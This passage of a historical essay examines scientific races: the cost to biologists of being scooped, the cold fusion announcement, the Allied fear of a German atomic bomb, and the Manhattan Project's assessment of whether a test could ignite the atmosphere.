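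Winning teams were only slightly better known than losing teams, so the gap in outcomes mostly reflects the result of the race. Losing lowered the chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points, from 88%, and the chance of appearing in a top-ten journal by about a fifth. Losers' papers received 21% fewer citations, which gave them 44% of the two papers' total. Losers' later work received 20% fewer citations over the next five years, and 34% fewer if they were new to research. Losing therefore does harm, but far less than in the many formal models that assume the winner takes everything.

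Structural biologists expect much worse. Hill and Stein asked them to imagine having just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance that someone else would publish first. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), a university summary, gives the number surveyed as 877, but the published paper reports 822, of whom 768 answered this question. The last column covers the races most like the imagined one, in which the winner published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser found out soon after depositing.

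| | Biologists' estimate | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing if beaten | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Respondents' estimate of the chance of being beaten is better compared with the measured rate of 8%, since the question described a very promising project. Their estimate is still more than three times as high. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions of being beaten. Hill and Stein counted only structures of the same or a closely related protein, and they concede that biologists may also have had other overlapping work in mind. Only 9% of those invited answered the survey, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to do so.

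An older survey suggests that the true risk of being beaten to a result lies between 3% and 27% per project. In 1974, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported that nearly two-thirds of scientists had been beaten at least once. A scientist would have a two-thirds chance of this after about 36 projects at a 3% risk, or after three or four at 27%. This is only a rough check, because Hagstrom's scientists worked in other fields and could be beaten at any stage of a project.

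The survey is the best quantitative evidence that scientists overestimate the threat from rivals. Overestimating how much they would lose by coming second may matter as much as overestimating the chance that it will happen. In the earlier example, a scientist with a 50% chance of having a rival would work for about 22 months if coming second reduced the reward by 21%, but would stop after 17 or 18 months if they expected to lose 59%. Hill and Stein didn't compare individual scientists' fears with the quality of their work, so the survey can't show how much of the actual rush comes from exaggerated fear.

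Better information might reduce the rush to publish, and so might a smaller reward for publishing first. Most of the citation gap between the first and second published papers disappears when both appear in the same journal, so editors have a large influence on how much scientists lose by coming second. Some journals now promise to consider papers whose findings a rival has just published. Structural biologists once by custom left a protein to whoever had first crystallised it, which ended the race before the slow work of building the model. The custom broke down as the field grew, and they now keep their projects secret.

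### Cold fusion

The cold fusion affair gives a better view of what one team thought about a rival, which the archive can't show. On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, which promised almost limitless cheap energy. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was working on a related effect.

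The two projects had begun separately. According to New Energy Times' *Timeline of the Early Conflict Between Steven Earl Jones and Martin Fleischmann*, which draws on Gary Taubes's history of the affair, the chemists began their work in Utah in 1984, and Jones and a colleague submitted a theoretical paper on another form of cold fusion in June 1985. Jones later reviewed the chemists' application for federal money, and they came to fear that he was trying to steal their discovery. The 1985 paper shows that Jones was interested in the subject before the chemists applied, but it doesn't show whether he took anything from their application.

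By March 1989 both teams were ready to publish. They met on 6 March, and although their accounts differ, they seem to have agreed to send their papers to *Nature* together on 24 March. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the University of Utah wanted to establish priority and pressed the chemists to move first. They sent a paper to another journal on 11 March and held the press conference one day before the agreed date. Jones, upset, then faxed his own paper to *Nature*.

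Jones's work therefore clearly affected the timing, since without it there would have been no joint date to get ahead of. The chemists were right that a rival was about to publish, but they had less to fear than they thought, because Jones claimed to have detected neutrons, not useful heat, and so did not threaten the commercial prize. The university also wanted priority, so it is hard to say how much of the hurry came from the chemists themselves.

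The haste left other scientists with little to check. Time described researchers trying to repeat the experiment from blurred faxes of the unpublished paper and television pictures of the apparatus. *Quest for Fusion* (Engineering & Science, 1989) reports that the attempt at the California Institute of Technology occupied a nuclear astrophysics facility for months. By June, Physics Today had reported that negative results outnumbered positive ones and that Pons had admitted errors in the neutron measurements.

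With more time, the chemists might have caught those errors before the announcement. They might still have made the same main claim, because Pons defended the heat measurements even after other laboratories had failed to reproduce them. The race helps to explain why they announced their results in March 1989, but not why their main claim was wrong.

A poor protein model or a mistaken energy claim wastes money and other people's time, but it doesn't kill anybody, and other scientists can correct it. These cases can therefore show whether competition makes scientists hurry, but not whether it makes them accept grave danger. A biologist who would skip a repeat experiment to publish first might still refuse a shortcut that could start an epidemic.

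## The atomic bomb project and the fear of a German bomb

Britain and the United States began work on the atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Germany had a small research programme but never tried to produce a bomb, so the Allies had no competitor in their rush to build one. So many of the records survive that historians can compare what the Allies believed at each stage with the evidence they had and with the actual situation in Germany.

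### A secret that physicists could not keep

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, a process Frisch named fission. If each split released more neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an explosion.

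Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, learned of nuclear fission in January 1939 and wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep secret any evidence that it released neutrons. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" and called a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means that people may die of it.

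Several American and British physicists agreed to hold back their papers, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the French thought a bomb was many years away and expected the secret to leak. They also believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question and would publish first. In fact, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

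In April 1939 Joliot's team reported that each fission released three or four neutrons. The report led physicists in Germany to write to the education ministry and the war office about uranium, and a British physicist decided to warn his government. An exaggerated fear of scientific rivals thus helped start the German research that Szilard had hoped to prevent.

### From Einstein's letter to the MAUD report

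That summer Szilard and his fellow refugee Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They asked Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, to help them warn Belgium. The plan became a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. Einstein (1939) noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

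This was thin evidence, but Germany was interested, and by September 1939 its army had put leading physicists to work on fission. The letter had little immediate effect. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which promised $6,000, and Szilard recalls that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), by Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, then refugees in Birmingham, made a bomb look practical. They calculated that it would need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Their figure was much too low, but the correct amount was still small enough for an aircraft to carry. They had no evidence of a German bomb and thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had had the same idea. They still recommended starting production quickly,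 because no shelter would protect people from such a weapon and the best reply would be a threat to use one in return. Britain did not have to build a bomb first to make that threat, as long as it was not far behind.

They were right about Germany. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) found that German scientists never produced anything equivalent to the memorandum, so their government never had a sound basis for deciding whether to build a bomb.

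The British set up a group to study the idea, and the origin of its code name shows how fear affected the way people interpreted evidence. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* describes how the physicist John Cockcroft took the words "Maud Ray Kent" in a cable for an anagram of "radium taken", which fitted reports that Germany was buying up radium. The group called itself the MAUD Committee, and its members learned only in 1943 that Maud Ray was a governess who had taught Niels Bohr's son English and lived in Kent.

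The *MAUD Committee Report* (1941) estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could produce material for three bombs a month, with the first ready by the end of 1943. Its evidence about Germany was that the Germans had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, a rare form of water useful in nuclear reactors, but the committee had concluded that heavy water was unlikely to be of immediate use in the war. The report recommended giving the bomb the highest priority. It added that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon, an argument that applied whether or not Germany was working on one.

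In the United States, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton warned in its May 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee* that "we must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage". In July, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, received a draft of the British report. *The MAUD Report*, a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, calls the British report the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October.

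Two years of warnings about Germany had brought Szilard and Fermi $6,000 and then a contract for $40,000. Once there was a costed plan for a working bomb, a presidential decision followed within months. The United States was also closer to war by then, so the plan may not fully explain the decision. But fear of a rival seems to have influenced the government much more once officials thought a bomb was achievable.

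### Opposite decisions in 1942

In June 1942 Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that German physicists were as able and well informed as his own. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, though it also supported Compton's case for speeding up his project. The Americans moved from research to production at about this time.

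Germany made the opposite decision the same year. The war in Russia was going badly, and the government had ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to be used. The army gave up the uranium project, which continued under a civilian research council. In June the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that building a bomb with the available resources would take at least three to five years. Speer then backed the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks, or some 200 times the uranium project's budget by Popp and colleagues' figures.

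Each side was also guessing about the other. The Allies overestimated the German project and hurried. German scientists knew that Americans were interested in fission, but they underestimated their rival. They thought it very unlikely that anyone could finish a bomb during the war, so they saw no need to hurry. In about 1944 a German official asked Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading physicist, whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and Heisenberg told him they could not.

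From July 1945, the British held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. The *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (1945), published by German History in Documents and Images, covers the night they learned of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first did not believe the news. He later said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed, but Hahn said he did not believe that.

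The recordings are more reliable evidence of what the scientists knew than of their motives. Even if the scientists didn't suspect the microphones, they had an obvious interest in agreeing on a respectable story before they went home. But they could hardly have faked their astonishment, or Heisenberg's mistakes. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein writes in The New York Review of Books that Heisenberg told Hahn that night that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and then estimated about a ton. A week later he gave his colleagues a much better figure of 16 kilograms, which he could have calculated years earlier if anyone had assigned him the task.

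Historians still disagree about how hard the Germans tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, argues that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had, although the state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists did no work on the physics of an explosion and neglected plutonium, a reactor-made element that can fuel a bomb. Both accounts agree that Germany had no programme to produce a bomb, which is what matters for judging the Allied belief.

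### What the hurry changed

The Americans did not know which method of making bomb material would work, so they paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee they built three kinds of plant to separate uranium-235, and at Hanford in Washington State they built reactors to make plutonium. They abandoned a fourth separation method, the centrifuge, in late 1943.

Suppose each of four methods has an even chance of working in time, independently of the others. Funding one method gives a government a 50% chance of getting a bomb in time, and funding all four gives it a 94% chance. Trying them one after another would be just as likely to work in the end, and probably cheaper, but it would take much longer. The uranium plants cost about $1.2 billion of the project's $2 billion, and by mid-August 1945 they had produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Hanford cost about $390 million, and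 by the end of the year it could supply enough plutonium for a bomb about every ten days.

The schedules also overlapped. Builders broke ground for the electromagnetic separation plant in February 1943, six months before the first experimental unit ran. At another Oak Ridge plant, which pumped uranium gas through metal membranes with millions of tiny holes, the construction force reached 19,600 in April 1944. Because the membranes were hard to make, no gas entered the plant until January 1945. The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944 but soon had to shut down for a time because its by-products were absorbing neutrons.

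These were mostly gambles with money, materials and labour. They show that the project put speed ahead of economy, but not that its leaders accepted a greater danger to human life. The best-known test of whether they did is the fear that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. It is also hard to say how much of the speed came from fear of Germany, because a country at war would have hurried to finish a decisive weapon even if no enemy had been working on one.

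Secrecy depended more directly on the fear of a German bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, describes keeping the project from the Germans as the main motive for much of this secrecy. American physicists began censoring themselves in the summer of 1940, well before the United States entered the war. Fermi had already reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many. German physicists measured their own graphite, found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of.

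Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He attributes the German choice to a mistaken measurement. Popp and colleagues say the measurement was correct for the German graphite, which was less pure. Even so, the Germans could have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth making.

Secrecy can't have been the main reason Germany had no bomb. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. German scientists read it and saw that the new element might be an explosive, but did almost nothing about it for a year and a half.

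### How the Allies learned that there was no German bomb

The Allies gathered most of their intelligence on the German project after the decision to build the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project, set up an intelligence group in late 1943. The same autumn he created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the advancing armies to find German laboratories, documents and physicists. The table shows how beliefs about the German project changed, according to Wellerstein.

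| Date | Who | View of the German project |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence | It was going nowhere |
| January 1944 | Groves | A German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he could not rule it out |
| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, US secretary of war | The United States was probably in a race |
| June 1944 | Stimson | The United States had been in a serious race at first |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of Alsos | Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one soon |
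| Spring 1945 | Alsos | Captured laboratories, materials and scientists confirmed this |

The British could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. Groves accepted that this evidence suggested Germany was not building a bomb, but he replied that the Allies could not safely disregard the threat until they had accounted for reports of German uranium stocks and German scientists' early interest in the subject.

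Some arithmetic shows why both positions made sense. Suppose Groves initially put the chance of a large German project at 50% and thought Allied agents had a 90% chance of spotting one. If they found nothing, he should have lowered his estimate to about 9%, close to the 10% that Rabi had refused to call remote. A general who treated any such chance as unacceptable would carry on, and only the occupation of Germany could bring the chance close enough to zero.

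However, an undetected German project would still have had to produce a bomb in time. The American effort had by then employed hundreds of thousands of people and needed enormous plants. Wellerstein observes that anyone who knew this had to imagine the Germans performing miracles to fear a German bomb. Groves's standard also accounted for the danger of stopping too soon but not for any danger in continuing.

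Scientific journals also offered evidence about the German program. Physicists in Germany published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the German journals in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, noticed a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, but warned that the ignorance might be feigned. A reader who suspects deception can explain away every reassuring sign, though a halt in German publication would have been alarming too. On the German side, Hahn noticed at the time, or at least remembered at Farm Hall, that papers on fission had disappeared from British and American journals.

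### Why almost everyone stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed because, as he explains in an account quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

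Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. Wellerstein cautions that other factors may have contributed to his departure.

Rotblat asked why others who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. The most common answer was that they were curious to see whether the theory would prove right, and thought a debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work against its further use once peace came. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let other people decide. This is one man's account, written forty years after he made the opposite choice, so it is better evidence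 that these motives existed than of how common each was.

Ignorance about Germany only partly explains why scientists kept working on the bomb. The project gave people only the information they needed for their own work, and few of them received intelligence about Germany. Security officers showed Rotblat's superior a dossier that accused Rotblat of spying. They dropped the accusation when its details proved false, but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. This secrecy may have kept others from asking in late 1944 whether the work should continue. But everyone knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and the work went on to the first test in July.

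Japan was still fighting, and American leaders had considered it as a target well before then. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had in mind using the bomb against Japan rather than Germany. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the project had also become so large and expensive that stopping it was out of the question. Continuing could have been rational. Suppose a bomb was worth $1 billion to the war against Japan and cost $2 billion in total. The project would not have been worth starting for that purpose, but once the government had spent $1.5 billion, finishing it would cost only another $500 million.

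A scientist who left would also have changed very little, because the project would have gone on. The scientist would only have lost any say in how the government used the result. The firms in the economic models described earlier face the same problem when they keep racing towards a technology they fear. Some scientists objected while staying on the project. In July 1945 Szilard, who had done much to start the work, organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender, and about 70 scientists signed. According to the Nuclear Museum, Edward Teller wanted to sign, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it by saying that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

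Fear of a German bomb explains why the project began, but not why it continued in 1945. By the time intelligence showed that Germany was not close to a bomb, the plants were largely built and the United States was still at war with Japan. The news persuaded one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, to leave the project.

### Whether it was reasonable to start

The fear of a German bomb had reasonable grounds, though it proved wrong. Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. It controlled uranium mines and, from 1940, the world's only large heavy-water plant, in occupied Norway. Wellerstein considers the fear arguably justified up to 1942, because the two sides were in similar positions until then. Even Popp and colleagues, who conclude that the threat was never real, think Germany might barely have managed to build a few plutonium bombs by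 1944 if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940. The Allies had no way of knowing that Germany had not begun such a project.

Starting research was also cheap compared with the danger it guarded against. The MAUD Committee thought that very large sums would not be needed until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant. If Hitler alone had obtained the bomb, Britain might have had no answer to it. Paying for research in 1940 or 1941 was a sensible precaution even if the chance of that happening was small, and both governments could still stop later.

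Einstein later called his letter to Roosevelt "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield suggests that the scientists' campaign may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, assuming the United States would not have made such an effort without it. This is a guess, since Frisch and Peierls had shown independently of Einstein's letter that a bomb was feasible, and one of the MAUD Committee's reasons for building it would still apply after the war with Germany.

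The decision to start the bomb project is easier to defend than the failure to check whether Germany was building a bomb. In August 1942 Peierls and his colleague Klaus Fuchs reviewed about six months of German physics papers and found little to alarm them. Compton had asked for more intelligence in a memo that June, but Groves did not set up his special intelligence group until more than a year later, and the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically. Having a few physicists read them would have cost almost nothing compared with the $2 billion programme. The physicists could not have proved that there was no German bomb, and Roosevelt might have wanted the weapon anyway. But he and his advisers could have asked in 1942 whether it was worth building for other reasons, before they committed the money and the factories.

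## The fear of igniting the atmosphere, and how the risk was judged acceptable

In July 1942, three years before the first atomic test, a few of the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that an atomic explosion might start nuclear reactions in the air or the sea that would spread around the planet.

The possibility of igniting the atmosphere came up at a small meeting in Berkeley, where Oppenheimer had gathered leading theorists to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023), the theorists reportedly settled the feasibility question quickly and spent the rest of the time on the hydrogen bomb. They hoped to use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei joined, or fused, and released more energy. Edward Teller then asked whether the nitrogen in the air might fuse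 too.

Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller was soon convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too after he returned from seeing Compton.

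### Energy gained and energy lost

Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires enormous heat. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if it heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared these two rates in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, numbered LA-602. Where a figure was uncertain, they used the value that made ignition more likely.

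- **Energy gained.** Two nitrogen nuclei can turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The physicists assumed that every reaction released this much, and that any two nitrogen nuclei that hit each other hard enough to touch would react.
- **Energy lost.** The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air lets most of these X-rays escape, so their energy can't keep the reaction going.
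- **Safety factor.** This is the energy lost divided by the energy gained. If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

The safety factor, the ratio of the energy the air would lose to the energy it would gain, was above 1 at every temperature. It was in the thousands at the lower temperatures they considered, and fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. At that point, fusion would have to be 60% faster than their exaggerated rate to match the energy loss.

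No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. The helium nuclei would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a smaller hot region. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would take all the energy from splitting more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, split about one kilogram. The physicists also expected at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy to be available for heating the nuclei, so the Trinity bomb was too small by a factor of more than 100 million.

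LA-602 also covers the case of a large fireball that traps its own radiation, as the one at Trinity did. At the temperatures needed for fusion, that radiation would hold more energy than fusion could supply.

The three physicists acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They called for further work because their argument was complex and rested on too few measurements.

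### What the physicists knew before the test

LA-602 can't be the calculation that cleared the Trinity test, because its authors finished it 13 months later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1942 | Teller raises the question and Bethe makes a first calculation |
| 1943 | Konopinski and Teller apparently write an unpublished report |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test |
| August 1946 | Konopinski, Marvin and Teller complete LA-602 |
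| Early 1950s | Oak Ridge builds an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse |
| 1979 | Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood publish a more complete calculation |

Bethe told Horgan that Konopinski's work at Los Alamos had settled the question, and that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. The earlier work probably used reasoning similar to that in LA-602, but without the 1943 report it is hard to know how complete that work was.

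Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, are more cautious than Bethe, noting that physicists could not call ignition impossible before Trinity because nobody had measured the relevant reactions. The Oak Ridge measurements later showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 assumed. Weaver and Wood found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the largest ever exploded.

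The physicists also sounded more certain as the years passed. Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported. Decades later he called it "simply impossible", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023). In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test because it relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. But Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the contrast.

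### Compton's three in a million

Many accounts say that Compton set a numerical limit on the risk. The figure comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *Manhattan Project Legacy* dates the article to March 1959. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation then showed it was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

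Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. LA-602 contains no probability of disaster, and a safety factor can't be converted into a probability without some estimate of how wrong its inputs might be. A factor of 1.6 could mean near certainty of safety if the inputs were known to within 1%, but very little assurance if they might be wrong by a factor of ten.

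Bethe gave more than one explanation for the number. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because the article made him look willing to gamble with humanity and he apparently never corrected it in the three years before his death in 1962. Nautilus is more sceptical of Buck. Many of her quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, which raises the question of how much of the interview took place.

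A magazine article published 14 years after the test is poor evidence that the project had a limit on acceptable risk and checked the risk against it. Bethe also said that Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's. If so, Compton could have had only other people's word that the risk was below any limit.

The world had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere amounted to about 7,000 deaths on average. The war killed more people than that on a typical day. If we count only people then alive, three in a million could have been a reasonable limit for a bomb that shortened the war by a day.

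However, this leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Kent argues that, to match the standards for radiation hazards, a risk of global catastrophe should be no higher than about one in a million billion a year, even if future lives are ignored. That is three billion times stricter than Compton's reported limit. Kent was writing about physics experiments in peacetime, and a government at war might accept a higher risk. But people in neutral countries would have shared the danger without any say in the decision.

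### Whether fear of Germany made the risk acceptable

Compton recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the terms of the race models, his enmity was below 1, because he considered a German victory less bad than a shared disaster. He published this recollection more than ten years after Germany's defeat, so he may have remembered his reasoning as more principled than it was. But his account is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of Hitler led him to accept the danger.

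Nautilus reports that because of the German threat, Compton and Oppenheimer saw no option but to continue the project while trying to work out the risk. Continuing did not yet endanger the atmosphere, since only an explosion could ignite it and the first was three years away. They could keep up with a possible rival and still cancel the test if they found the risk was too high.

By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the leading theorists had long considered the question of atmospheric ignition settled. Bethe said that at the test he worried only about whether the bomb would work. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. These physicists believed there was no serious danger, so they were not knowingly accepting one to win a race.

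The early calculations also took little time, so they hardly forced the physicists to choose between speed and safety. Experiments might have forced that choice. Wiescher and Langanke write that Compton and Oppenheimer concluded in 1942 that more experiments would be needed to rule out ignition, but nobody measured nitrogen fusion until after the war. The project may have skipped the measurement to save time, or because the theorists thought they no longer needed it. If the reason was to save time, the race affected the standard of proof, even though it didn't make anyone accept a known danger.

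Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that a German test would have been just as dangerous if Teller's fear had been correct. American restraint alone would not have been enough to protect the world in that case. Warning Germany might have helped, because its leaders also had nothing to gain from igniting the atmosphere, but it would have revealed the American project.

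The Germans had a similar worry, though about fission instead of fusion. Speer recalled asking Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be controlled with certainty, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. In Nautilus's view, this worry was not why Germany gave up on a bomb.

### Who decided and who knew

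A handful of theorists judged the danger, and almost all of them were working on the bomb. Groves, Oppenheimer and President Truman could each have stopped the test. There appears to be no record of anyone asking Roosevelt or Truman whether the risk was acceptable.

Some senior officials at the test had at least heard of the idea. James Conant, a leader of the government's wartime research, recalled that people had joked about it a few minutes before the explosion. The flash was so much larger and longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Conant was a chemist, not a nuclear physicist, so his reaction is weak evidence of how good the calculations were, but it suggests that not everyone in charge fully shared the theorists' confidence.

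Ord gives the physicists credit for taking Teller's question seriously, but criticises how they answered it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe because it would greatly benefit their country. Ord adds that it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a few scientists, to decide for everyone whether the risk had been checked thoroughly enough.

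### The chance that the calculation was wrong

A safety calculation gives the risk on the assumption that the calculation is right. The full risk also includes the chance that it is wrong:

*total risk* = (chance it is right × risk if right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if wrong).

Suppose physicists calculate that a test has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake. If they have, the risk is one in 100. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure and three times Compton's reported limit. Making the calculated figure smaller would hardly reduce the total risk, because almost all of it comes from the possible mistake.

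Ord's main evidence that such mistakes happen is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb produced 15 megatons, while Los Alamos had expected about 5, or between four and six according to the early account in *Experiment in Annihilation*.

The bomb's fuel was lithium, 40% lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that the scientists' model left out the reactions of lithium-7. When neutrons from the explosion struck the lithium-7, it reacted and added to the blast. Ord says it contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and affected ships outside the calculated danger zone, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

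Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%. American weapons scientists made such an error in the Castle Bravo test, even though they knew more about fusion by then and had spent longer on the problem. But Ord chose this test because it went wrong, so it can't show how often such calculations fail.

The two calculations also had different aims. For Castle Bravo, the scientists tried to predict the size of the explosion, so being wrong by a factor of three was a failure. LA-602 only had to show that ignition was out of reach, and its margin in bomb size was a factor of more than 100 million, so an error of a factor of three would have made no practical difference. However, the Castle Bravo error came from leaving out a reaction, and an omission in LA-602 could still have been dangerous.

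Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 also left out the reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. This reaction did not make ignition any more likely, but by the 1960s bomb tests had roughly doubled the proportion of this carbon in the world's atmosphere.

The Berkeley group's other predictions about fusion were mixed. In 1942 they concluded that one method of making a hydrogen bomb was "guaranteed to work", but building one took another ten years. Bethe admitted to Horgan that they had thought deuterium would be much easier to ignite than it was. An error in this direction made air look more dangerous than it was.

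They also made an error in the other direction. Chadwick and colleagues write that physicists at Purdue University measured fusion between deuterium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, in 1943. The rate was so high that Bethe did not believe it at first. Later measurements at Los Alamos showed that, at the energies that matter for a weapon, this reaction was about 100 times as likely as fusion between two deuterium nuclei.

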